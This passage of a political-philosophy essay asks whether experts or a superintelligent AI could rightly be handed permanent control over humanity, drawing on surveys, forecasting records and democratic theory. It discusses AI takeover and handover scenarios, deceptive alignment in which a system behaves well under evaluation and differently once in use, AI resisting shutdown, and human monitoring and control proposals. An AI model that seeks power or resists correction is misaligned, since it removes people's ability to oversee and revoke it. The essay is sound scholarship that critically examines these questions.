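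The Statement does not specify how to measure consensus or public support, and a poll, a referendum and a legislative vote could easily produce different results. It also concerns building superintelligence, not letting it rule. One of its conditions is that humans can control the technology, so meeting both conditions would not authorise anyone to give that control away.

A weaker rule could require only that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more capable systems. It would keep something like the scientific half of the Statement's test but give the public no veto of its own.

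## Whether anyone has the knowledge the claim assumes

So far we have assumed that the panel has good judgement about succession. Estlund's knowledge tenet requires only that some people know better than others. But a person can know more than anyone else about a question and still know very little, and justifying an order to end human control permanently would take a lot of knowledge.

### What the panel would have to know

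The panel would have to judge how AI systems would behave once nobody could overrule them, whether people could take back control if things went badly, and whether the resulting world would be better than one still run by humans. Forecasters have a checkable record on only a small part of this, namely what AI systems will be able to do over the next few years.

An AI system's behaviour is harder to predict than its abilities. Researchers test whether AI systems deceive people or resist oversight, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such tests, concludes that they give only weak support to scenarios in which humans lose control. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and warns against inferring that the risk is low. A researcher who is sure that AI systems would look after us, or that they would turn on us,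 has therefore gone well beyond the evidence.

People could test on a small scale whether handing control to AI is reversible, though nobody has ever handed over a whole civilisation and then tried to take it back. For example, the company that runs the power grid could switch off its AI system for a weekend and see whether the engineers coped. The result would be weak evidence of what would happen after 20 years of dependence, or if the system resisted being switched off.

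Nobody could check whether the new world was better. Even a century after a handover, people with different values could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the panel had been right.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity had 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

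By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. Four questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests, including when one would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The four results all depended on the same fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about the forecasters than to four.

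The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This supports the knowledge tenet for short-range forecasts. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

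Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about extinction. If that holds generally, the panel's record of being right 90% of the time is very weak evidence that its long-range judgement is right. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one tournament and 38 questions, but the panel's defenders have no comparable evidence for their view.

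Experts can get better at forecasting when they find out how their forecasts turned out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters had not. One-year forecasts can be quite good, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows by comparing median predictions with results on several tests. The forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%, though they missed by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. But experts need repeated attempts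 to learn this way, which permanent succession would not allow.

### Disagreement among AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey of AI researchers from the autumn of 2023, the largest of its kind at the time. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. They asked some respondents how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When they asked instead how likely it was that human inability to control AI systems would cause such an outcome, the median was 10%.

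The spread is more striking than the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. All the respondents had published peer-reviewed AI research in the previous year.

The wording of a question also changed the answers a great deal. The researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and someone with a firm grasp of the subject should not put them 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

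Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median of 5%. So the median probably doesn't come from a few worried researchers, though the figure is still a guess. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ.

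A more recent survey by University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use at nearly 11%. Only 1% named the loss of human agency through automation, the worry closest to succession. Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which are already happening.

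Disagreement this wide means that most AI researchers must be far from the right answer, whatever it is. But one of them may still have understood the matter perfectly, and Estlund's tenet doesn't require the others to recognise that she has. An answer of 5% isn't safe just because it lies in the middle. Some of the disagreement may not be about facts, because people who admire AI government might not count a comfortable life under it as "severe disempowerment".

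Whoever chose the panel would also strongly influence its verdict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. Learning about safety may have made researchers more worried, or those who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it. Either way, 200 leading machine learning researchers and 200 safety specialists might reach opposite verdicts, and both groups could fairly claim to know the most about AI.

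In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they were told to assume AI would progress. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years at 2% if progress was slow until 2030, and at 10% if it was rapid. It is sensible for the estimate to depend on the pace of progress, but experts and superforecasters misjudged that pace in the 2022 tournament.

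### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than other people. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts and 5,410 US adults in 2024, and published the comparison in 2025. It found that 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The difference might come from knowledge, since people who understand a technology often fear it less. It might also come from who becomes an AI expert, which is Estlund's demographic objection. The Pew figures give some support to this second explanation, since 63% of the male experts expected a positive effect but only 36% of the female experts did. If knowledge of AI were enough to produce optimism, those percentages would probably be closer. Men far outnumbered women among the experts in both the AI Impacts and Pew surveys,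 so a panel drawn from the same population would probably be more hopeful than one with equal numbers of men and women.

Ordinary people seem to dislike where AI is going without expecting more disasters than experts do. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

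In a November 2026 poll, Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 US adults on the futures that AI companies describe as success. It found that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo (2026) discusses the results in *Building an unpopular world* and concludes that Americans are rejecting even AI that has gone right.

Other polls from 2026 suggest the same, though their questions are less direct. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, covers an October AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted humans to keep AI under control. These large majorities probably overstate how firm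 people's views are, because it is easy to agree to an off switch when nobody mentions the drawbacks.

In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked likely voters under 40 whether they would take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. The question first reminded them that many Americans are unhappy with their officials. 41% were in favour and 49% were against. The age group and the wording both probably raised support, but a large minority of younger voters is at least willing to say yes.

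Whether a world is better depends partly on whether the people in it want to live there, and a poll is better evidence of that than anything the panel knows about machine learning. People can be wrong about what they would enjoy, so a poll can't establish whether succession would be good. But the panel would have to explain why most people would be glad to live in a world they now say they don't want.

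### Majorities and shared errors

A group might be reliable enough even if no individual is. Condorcet's theorem gives this some support, because when people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their mistakes tend to cancel out in a majority vote.

If 11 experts judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98.8% of the time. If 1,001 ordinary voters also judge independently and each is right only 55% of the time, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time. The voters' majority is more reliable than the experts', even though any one expert is a much better judge than any one voter.

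But the theorem also works in reverse. If the 1,001 voters are each right 49% of the time, six percentage points less often than before, their majority goes from being nearly always right to being right only about 26% of the time. To know which result applies to a vote on succession, someone would have to measure quite precisely how good people are at judging successions. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust the public on this question, or whether to trust the experts.

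The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose the 11 experts all learned from the same textbook, and on one question in ten it misleads them all. On the other nine they judge independently, and each is right eight times out of nine. Each expert is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 90% of the time instead of 98.8%. Adding more experts who learned from the same textbook could not raise that above 90%.

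Voters share errors too. If the public's 60% accuracy in the panel example came from a majority vote of 1,001 independent voters, each would be right just 50.4% of the time. It is more natural to think that each voter does better than that, but that voters often go wrong together because they hear the same stories and have the same fears.

Agreement can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Such close agreement would be impressive among 241 people who had studied the question separately, but Kauk points out that the models' answers are not independent, since they probably echo the same training data, including published surveys of experts. Similarly, if the panel's 200 members attended the same few universities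 and work for the same few companies, their unanimous verdict might be little stronger as evidence than one member's opinion.

### Landemore's case for diverse groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the way to avoid shared errors is to include people who think differently. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of the ablest people. She relies on a proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a random selection of problem solvers does better than a team of the best ones.

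If the best experts have all learned the same method, they can all get stuck on the same answer and miss a better one. A more varied group includes less skilled people, but when one of them is stuck, another may know how to go on. The engineer at the power grid might see a flaw in the plan for succession that 200 AI researchers had missed, because she knows what happens when the automatic controls fail in a storm. Landemore adds that nobody can tell in advance whose knowledge will matter, which is a reason to include everyone.

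She also uses Page's formula for predictions, in which the square of a group's error equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose one forecaster says 10, another says 30, and the answer is 22. Their errors are 12 and 8, so the average squared error is (144 + 64)/2, or 104. Their predictions each lie 10 from the average of 20, so the variance is 100. The group's squared error is therefore 4, and the average of 20 misses by just 2 because the forecasters were wrong in opposite directions. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though no better than extending the trend.

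The main criticism of Hong and Page's theorem is that it follows almost trivially from its assumptions, as the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that the problem solvers all rank the possible answers in the same way, and that whenever the group is short of the best answer, someone in it can find a better one. But in politics, people often can't agree that a proposal is an improvement even when they have it in front of them.

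This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to succession as a whole, since people disagree about whether giving up self-government for safety would be an improvement. Landemore's argument works better on the narrower questions that make up the decision. Most people could recognise a good answer to whether hospitals would cope if an AI system failed, or whether engineers could take back control of the grid. A group that included nurses and engineers would probably answer those questions better than the panel alone.

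If the panel's members share a blind spot, they may also share a tendency to dismiss the people who point it out, and those people are harder to dismiss if they have votes. That is a reason to give them votes even if the panel offers, as Estlund's wise few could, to listen to everyone before deciding by itself.

### The unilateralist's curse

Voting and discussion help only if nobody can act without them. When several people can each act alone, the one who thinks most favourably of the plan decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

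Suppose ten developers can each bring about succession on their own, and that succession would be a mistake. Each developer studies the matter in good faith and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. If a majority of the ten had to agree, the chance of the same mistake would be about three in a million.

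Every developer in this example is more reliable than the panel, which is wrong 10% of the time. If ten independent panels with that error rate could each act alone, the chance of a mistaken succession would be about 65%. So even if knowing best gave someone the right to act, it would be dangerous for everyone who met the standard to use that right separately.

When developers share the same errors, it is less likely that at least one of them is wrong, but a majority is also less reliable. If all ten relied on the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would be only 5%. Requiring a majority would then give no extra protection, because whenever one developer was wrong, the other nine would be too.

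In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep quiet about work that might lead to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the others soon stopped withholding theirs. Joliot may have had good reasons, but his group had decided the matter for all of them.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should bring their actions closer to what the group would decide, for example by sharing their evidence, taking a vote or letting one member decide. A developer who is about to go ahead alone should also ask why the other nine haven't. She may be the only one who understands the situation, but she would feel just as sure of that if she were the one who had made a mistake.

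Requiring every developer to approve succession could block it even if it were good. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a good succession about 40% of the time. Its supporters could try again with new evidence, but nobody could try again after a mistaken succession. A majority rule would avoid most mistakes in both directions if the developers' errors were independent, but that is unlikely for ten companies that hire from the same universities and read the same papers. A majority of developers would also still have no authority over everyone else.

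## When the AI itself is said to know best

Perhaps handover could be justified without any human having a right to rule. Some supporters of handover say a superintelligent AI should govern because it would do so better than any person, majority or panel. Such an AI might be right far more than 90% of the time, and it would not belong to any social class or profession whose interests it might favour.

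### Government as a service

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* separates two views that critics tend to conflate. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander uses "successionism" for the view that AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests. "Handoverism" is the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that giving control to aligned AI systems may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

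If government is a service, there seems to be little reason for humans to go on providing it once machines do it better, just as nobody insists that a person sort the post by hand. Bad government kills people through wars, famines and neglected diseases, so a great many people could die if humans kept control out of pride. The argument also avoids most of the usual objections to rule by experts, because it assumes that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that it has the aims people wanted it to have. Those objections include Mill's fear that educated voters would pass laws for their own class and Dahl's doubt that any group had the virtue to be guardians.

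Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". If the names are a guide, they would give AI very different amounts of power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, and several times removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed it. An AI like either of these would presumably leave people to run most of their own affairs, whereas a president or parliament helps run the country every day.

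Alexander's assumptions lead quite naturally to letting a "God" arrange the world as it sees fit, reckless as that sounds. If an AI shares your aims and has better judgement than you do, any order more specific than those aims is either useless or harmful. Suppose you tell it to reduce poverty by raising the minimum wage. Your instruction changes nothing if the AI already thinks that is the best way, and makes things worse if it knows a better one.

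People may also want to make some choices themselves, such as whom to marry, even if a matchmaker would never pick the wrong spouse. But Alexander's defenders can reply that a fully aligned AI would know this and leave people the choices they cared about. So the argument doesn't depend on people wanting only comfort.

The comparison with services is less convincing when governments give orders. A firm that collects rubbish can't imprison people who would rather take it to the tip themselves, but a government can make them pay for the collection and punish them if they refuse. Even if AI would collect rubbish or process tax returns better than people, it wouldn't follow that it has the right to make the law.

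### Whether better judgement gives an AI authority

The panel could therefore change its announcement to say that its 200 members don't want to rule anyone. They have built a superintelligent AI, satisfied themselves that it is aligned, and put it in charge. The engineer at the power grid now receives orders from the AI.

A person told that the AI knows best can ask whether its better judgement gives her a duty to obey it, and whether the researchers had any right to put it in charge. The answers could differ. For example, a conqueror might impose an excellent constitution despite having no right to be there. The opposite could happen if a legislature used its rightful power to appoint a commission but filled it with incompetent people.

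The argument for the AI's authority has the same gap as the argument for the panel's. Both assume that whoever knows best may rule, which doesn't become more plausible as the ruler becomes cleverer. If knowing a little better than the engineer doesn't make someone her boss, defenders of the AI's authority need a further reason why knowing vastly better would.

The AI's advantage over the engineer might be as large as an adult's over a child, and Estlund allows that so large a gap might justify unequal power. But the engineer can still run her own life as well as she could before the AI arrived, so if people keep their rights as long as they meet some level of competence, the AI's arrival doesn't take hers away. A defender could answer that the level depends on the task. Someone who could run a medieval village well might be a danger in charge of a nuclear reactor, and a world full of superintelligent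 systems might be more like the reactor. This could well be true of some decisions, such as how to stop another AI's cyberattack, but it is hard to believe of everything that governments decide.

An AI may meet Estlund's acceptability requirement more easily than human experts can. A sane person can doubt that AI researchers are wise, but she would be silly to doubt that a good chess program plays better than she does. After decades of outstanding results, an AI might meet the requirement even though the pope and Mill's graduates do not.

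But chess players agree about who has won, while citizens often disagree about whether a government has succeeded. The conjectural objection is also unusually strong when applied to an AI. A company could train one system and run millions of copies, all with the same hidden flaw, so that no copy would notice the others' mistakes. The people who build AI systems worry about this too.

Perhaps the AI could avoid imposing its own views by working out what people want. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer called Multivac interviews a single voter each year and decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss the story alongside real systems that collect opinions from many people and look for statements that opposing groups would endorse. They think such systems can help people find hidden common ground, but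 they call it dangerously misguided to make the results binding.

Their main reason is that the will of a whole people is indeterminate. Some accounts of it are more faithful than others, but there is no collective will apart from the procedures that people use to express it. They compare the output of these systems to a compass, which helps travellers find their way without fixing the route. If this is right, a superintelligence could know each person's opinions perfectly and still not find one correct answer to what the people want. Treating its answer as binding would be a new kind of epistocracy, in which the expert claims to know the voters' own minds. The objection doesn't apply to an AI that claims to know what is good for people regardless of what they want, but such an AI can't claim to be only carrying out their will.

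### Who certifies the AI

Alexander's argument depends on the AI being fully aligned, so somebody has to establish that it is. Suppose one in ten of the systems the panel tests is aligned, and the panel's tests are right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned systems. Out of 100 systems, nine of the ten aligned ones would pass, but so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A certified system would therefore have only an even chance of being aligned. If the tests were right 99% of the time, about one certified system in 12 would still be misaligned. Nobody knows what share of superintelligent systems would be aligned, so nobody can say how reliable such a certificate would be.

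The certificate also contains a moral judgement, because an AI has to be aligned with somebody's aims. Zhou doubts that full alignment is possible even in principle. He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers. He thinks the losers would be right to reject their loss of power.

Zhou concludes that nobody owes allegiance to any single force that claims authority over all those wills. As it stands, this seems to count against every government, since they all constantly settle conflicts that not everyone can win. His argument is stronger when it focuses on permanence. People who lose an election can try again at the next, but people whose aims the certifiers left out, or ranked too low, might never get another chance.

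Researchers who say "we don't rule, the AI does" have still made a major political decision, because they decided that the AI was good enough to rule and whose aims it should serve. Cardinals who elect a pope don't claim to be pope, but they do choose who will lead the Church. The researchers had no authority to order succession directly, and choosing an AI to rule requires the same authority.

The people who certify an AI's alignment may not be neutral either. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. This is one newcomer's estimate, and the real figures could be quite different. If the estimate is roughly right, many of the people best able to check an AI's alignment already hope that some AI will pass.

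The people building an AI that is said to know best might also have to hurry. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses another essay by Alexander, who wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C". Under this plan, the good AI companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin admires Alexander but thinks plan C amounts to the same thing as openly domineering plans. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore get there first. He believes the Bay Area's AI thinkers have gone from seeking large coalitions to seeking small ones.

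Plan C covers building and releasing AI, not letting it rule. But if a handover followed such a race, a few companies would be certifying the AI under a deadline set by their competitors, so the "our" in Alexander's "our own satisfaction" would refer to very few people.

The researchers could ask the AI whether it should govern, but its answer wouldn't help them certify that it knows best, since a misaligned system that wanted power would also say yes. A superintelligence with excellent moral judgement might say no. If Estlund is right that knowing best doesn't make anyone boss, it would presumably know that, and if people asked it to arrange the world as it saw fit, it might begin by returning the decision to them.

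### Rulers whose reasons nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's ideas to the algorithms that officials were then increasingly relying on for bureaucratic and legal decisions. His argument parallels the one about epistocracy. If a decision procedure is better when it tends to reach good outcomes, and algorithms reach them more reliably than people do, there is a strong case for letting algorithms decide. But people should also be able to take part in the decisions that govern them and understand the reasons for those decisions, and algorithms can make both harder.

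Danaher considered both resisting the use of algorithms and accommodating it, for example by having people review the results or by improving people's own abilities. He doubted that either would work unless we gave up other things we value. A reviewer who can't follow an algorithm's reasoning can only approve the result or reject it blindly.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and subjects have minds of roughly the same kind and power. The assumption was safe as long as all rulers were human. Rost tests it on a superintelligence with binding authority over a limited range of problems, a much more modest arrangement than Alexander's "God".

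On Rost's reading, Estlund and Viehoff don't dispute that experts know more, but both deny that this gives them the right to rule, so evidence of the AI's superior ability doesn't answer them. This is truer of Estlund, because part of Viehoff's case is that people can't identify moral experts well enough, and a superintelligence might make that easier. Viehoff's argument about living as equals doesn't have this weakness.

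Christiano wants institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Rost points out that a superintelligence might treat everyone fairly without anyone being able to tell, so Christiano's theory would count against even a fair one as ruler. Landemore's defence of democracy, by contrast, is weaker when the rival is a superintelligence. She argues that varied groups can outperform the ablest individuals, but her examples all involve human minds, and Rost doubts that the advantage must carry over to a contest with a very different kind of mind.

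Raz's view of authority offers what Rost calls a narrower path. On this view, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning if they can see from its record that following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they must be able to judge that record. If an AI spends billions on flood defences and no flood comes, people may have only the AI's word that there would have been one without them.

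Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates a person if they have uncontrolled power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. Rost concludes that a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. This weakens the reply that an aligned AI would leave people the choices they cared about, because people would keep those choices only as long as the AI allowed it.

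Rost finds fiduciary theory the easiest to reconcile with AI government. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent holds that a state's authority comes from its duty to act in its people's interest, much as a trustee acts for a child who didn't choose her. But the arrangement must remain revocable, and the people may not be able to tell when they should revoke it.

Rost then sets out six conditions that a governing AI should meet: legitimacy, accountability, correction by humans, freedom from domination, limits on its remit, and resilience under stress. The superintelligence fails four of them for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions could deal with the failures of remit and resilience. The other two require new political theory, because nobody has explained how to justify power with reasons that citizens can't follow, or how to avoid domination when the gap in ability is permanent.

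Checks that normally work separately also begin to fail together. A parliament can question a central bank's governor, a court can review the bank's decisions, and journalists can expose its mistakes. If three independent checks each miss a serious fault 10% of the time, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on understanding the same superintelligence, and nobody understands it, a fault that escapes one will probably escape the others too.

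Rost may be asking for more comparability than government needs. Few voters can follow a central bank's economic models. People can also often check an answer they couldn't have found. Buterin mentions that AI has now reached the point of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician who could never have discovered a proof may still be able to follow one. A superintelligence might be very good at explaining its decisions in terms ordinary people understand. But it would then also be very good at persuading them, and a citizen convinced by its explanation would have trouble knowing whether she had understood the reasons or only been persuaded.

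### A long record of success

The most practical reply is to hand over power gradually. An AI could start with a small share of government, publish all its decisions, and receive more power only as the results came in. After 50 good years, the engineer would have far better evidence about it than a panel's certificate could provide.

A long record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it looks. Suppose an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it makes a major decision, independently of the others. It would have about a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 decisions without one (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Over the next 10,000 decisions, it would almost certainly cause at least one. People who gave it permanent power because those first 1,000 decisions went well would be making a terrible mistake, even though their evidence seemed excellent.

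The AI would also have built its record while people could still switch it off. Rost cites work on "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well during evaluation but pursues different goals once in use. Even without deception, 50 years of good behaviour under supervision might be a poor guide to how a system would behave without it.

Good results are a reason to renew an AI's powers, as they are to re-elect a government. But it is much harder to see why they would be a reason to give up the right to refuse renewal.

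A defender might therefore settle for revocable powers. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even when it has incentives to resist. Rost adds that identifiable human institutions must have both the authority to override the system and the abilities needed to use that authority. A legislature that needs the AI's help to decide whether to switch it off doesn't really control it. Rost also expects constant pressure to expand the AI's role, because the AI would do almost any task better than the people doing it now.

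If such an arrangement worked, it would answer many of the objections to government by AI. It would also fall short of handover.

### The complaint that there is no stable alternative

Mowshowitz thinks opponents of handover have avoided the hard question of what they would do instead. In his view, the alternatives people suggest either involve something worse or would soon fail. A country that kept humans in charge of every important decision might fall behind one that let its AI systems act on their own, and then feel pressure to copy it. He calls the result "The Plan is No Plan".

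Boaz Barak offers one of the more detailed alternatives. He wants people to stay in charge of AI systems through monitoring and control, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's account but points out that the plan needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

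This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants both superintelligence and human control. Earlier, the panel had no good answer to the point that nobody has to order succession. But once superintelligent systems exist, there has to be some arrangement between them and humans, just as a country has to have some electorate. If every arrangement that kept humans in control would quickly collapse, objecting that handover was unjust would not help much. People might then reasonably choose the least bad handover, perhaps one that gives AI the limited role of a night watchman rather than the powers of a god.

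But the complaint is about which arrangements would last. It doesn't give the AI authority or give anyone the right to put it in charge. The only alternative Mowshowitz accepts is not building superintelligent AI. As long as people can still choose that, the handover he describes is necessary only if someone decides to build superintelligent AI, and no one has made that decision yet. Those who make it can't defend the handover by saying that the existence of superintelligence left them no choice.

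Not building superintelligence may also be unstable, because a ban would have to bind rival countries as well as companies, and some might cheat. Supporters of a ban need to explain how to enforce it, just as Barak needs to explain how to enforce a cap. But a government could lift the ban if someone later found a stable way for people to live with superintelligence and remain in control.
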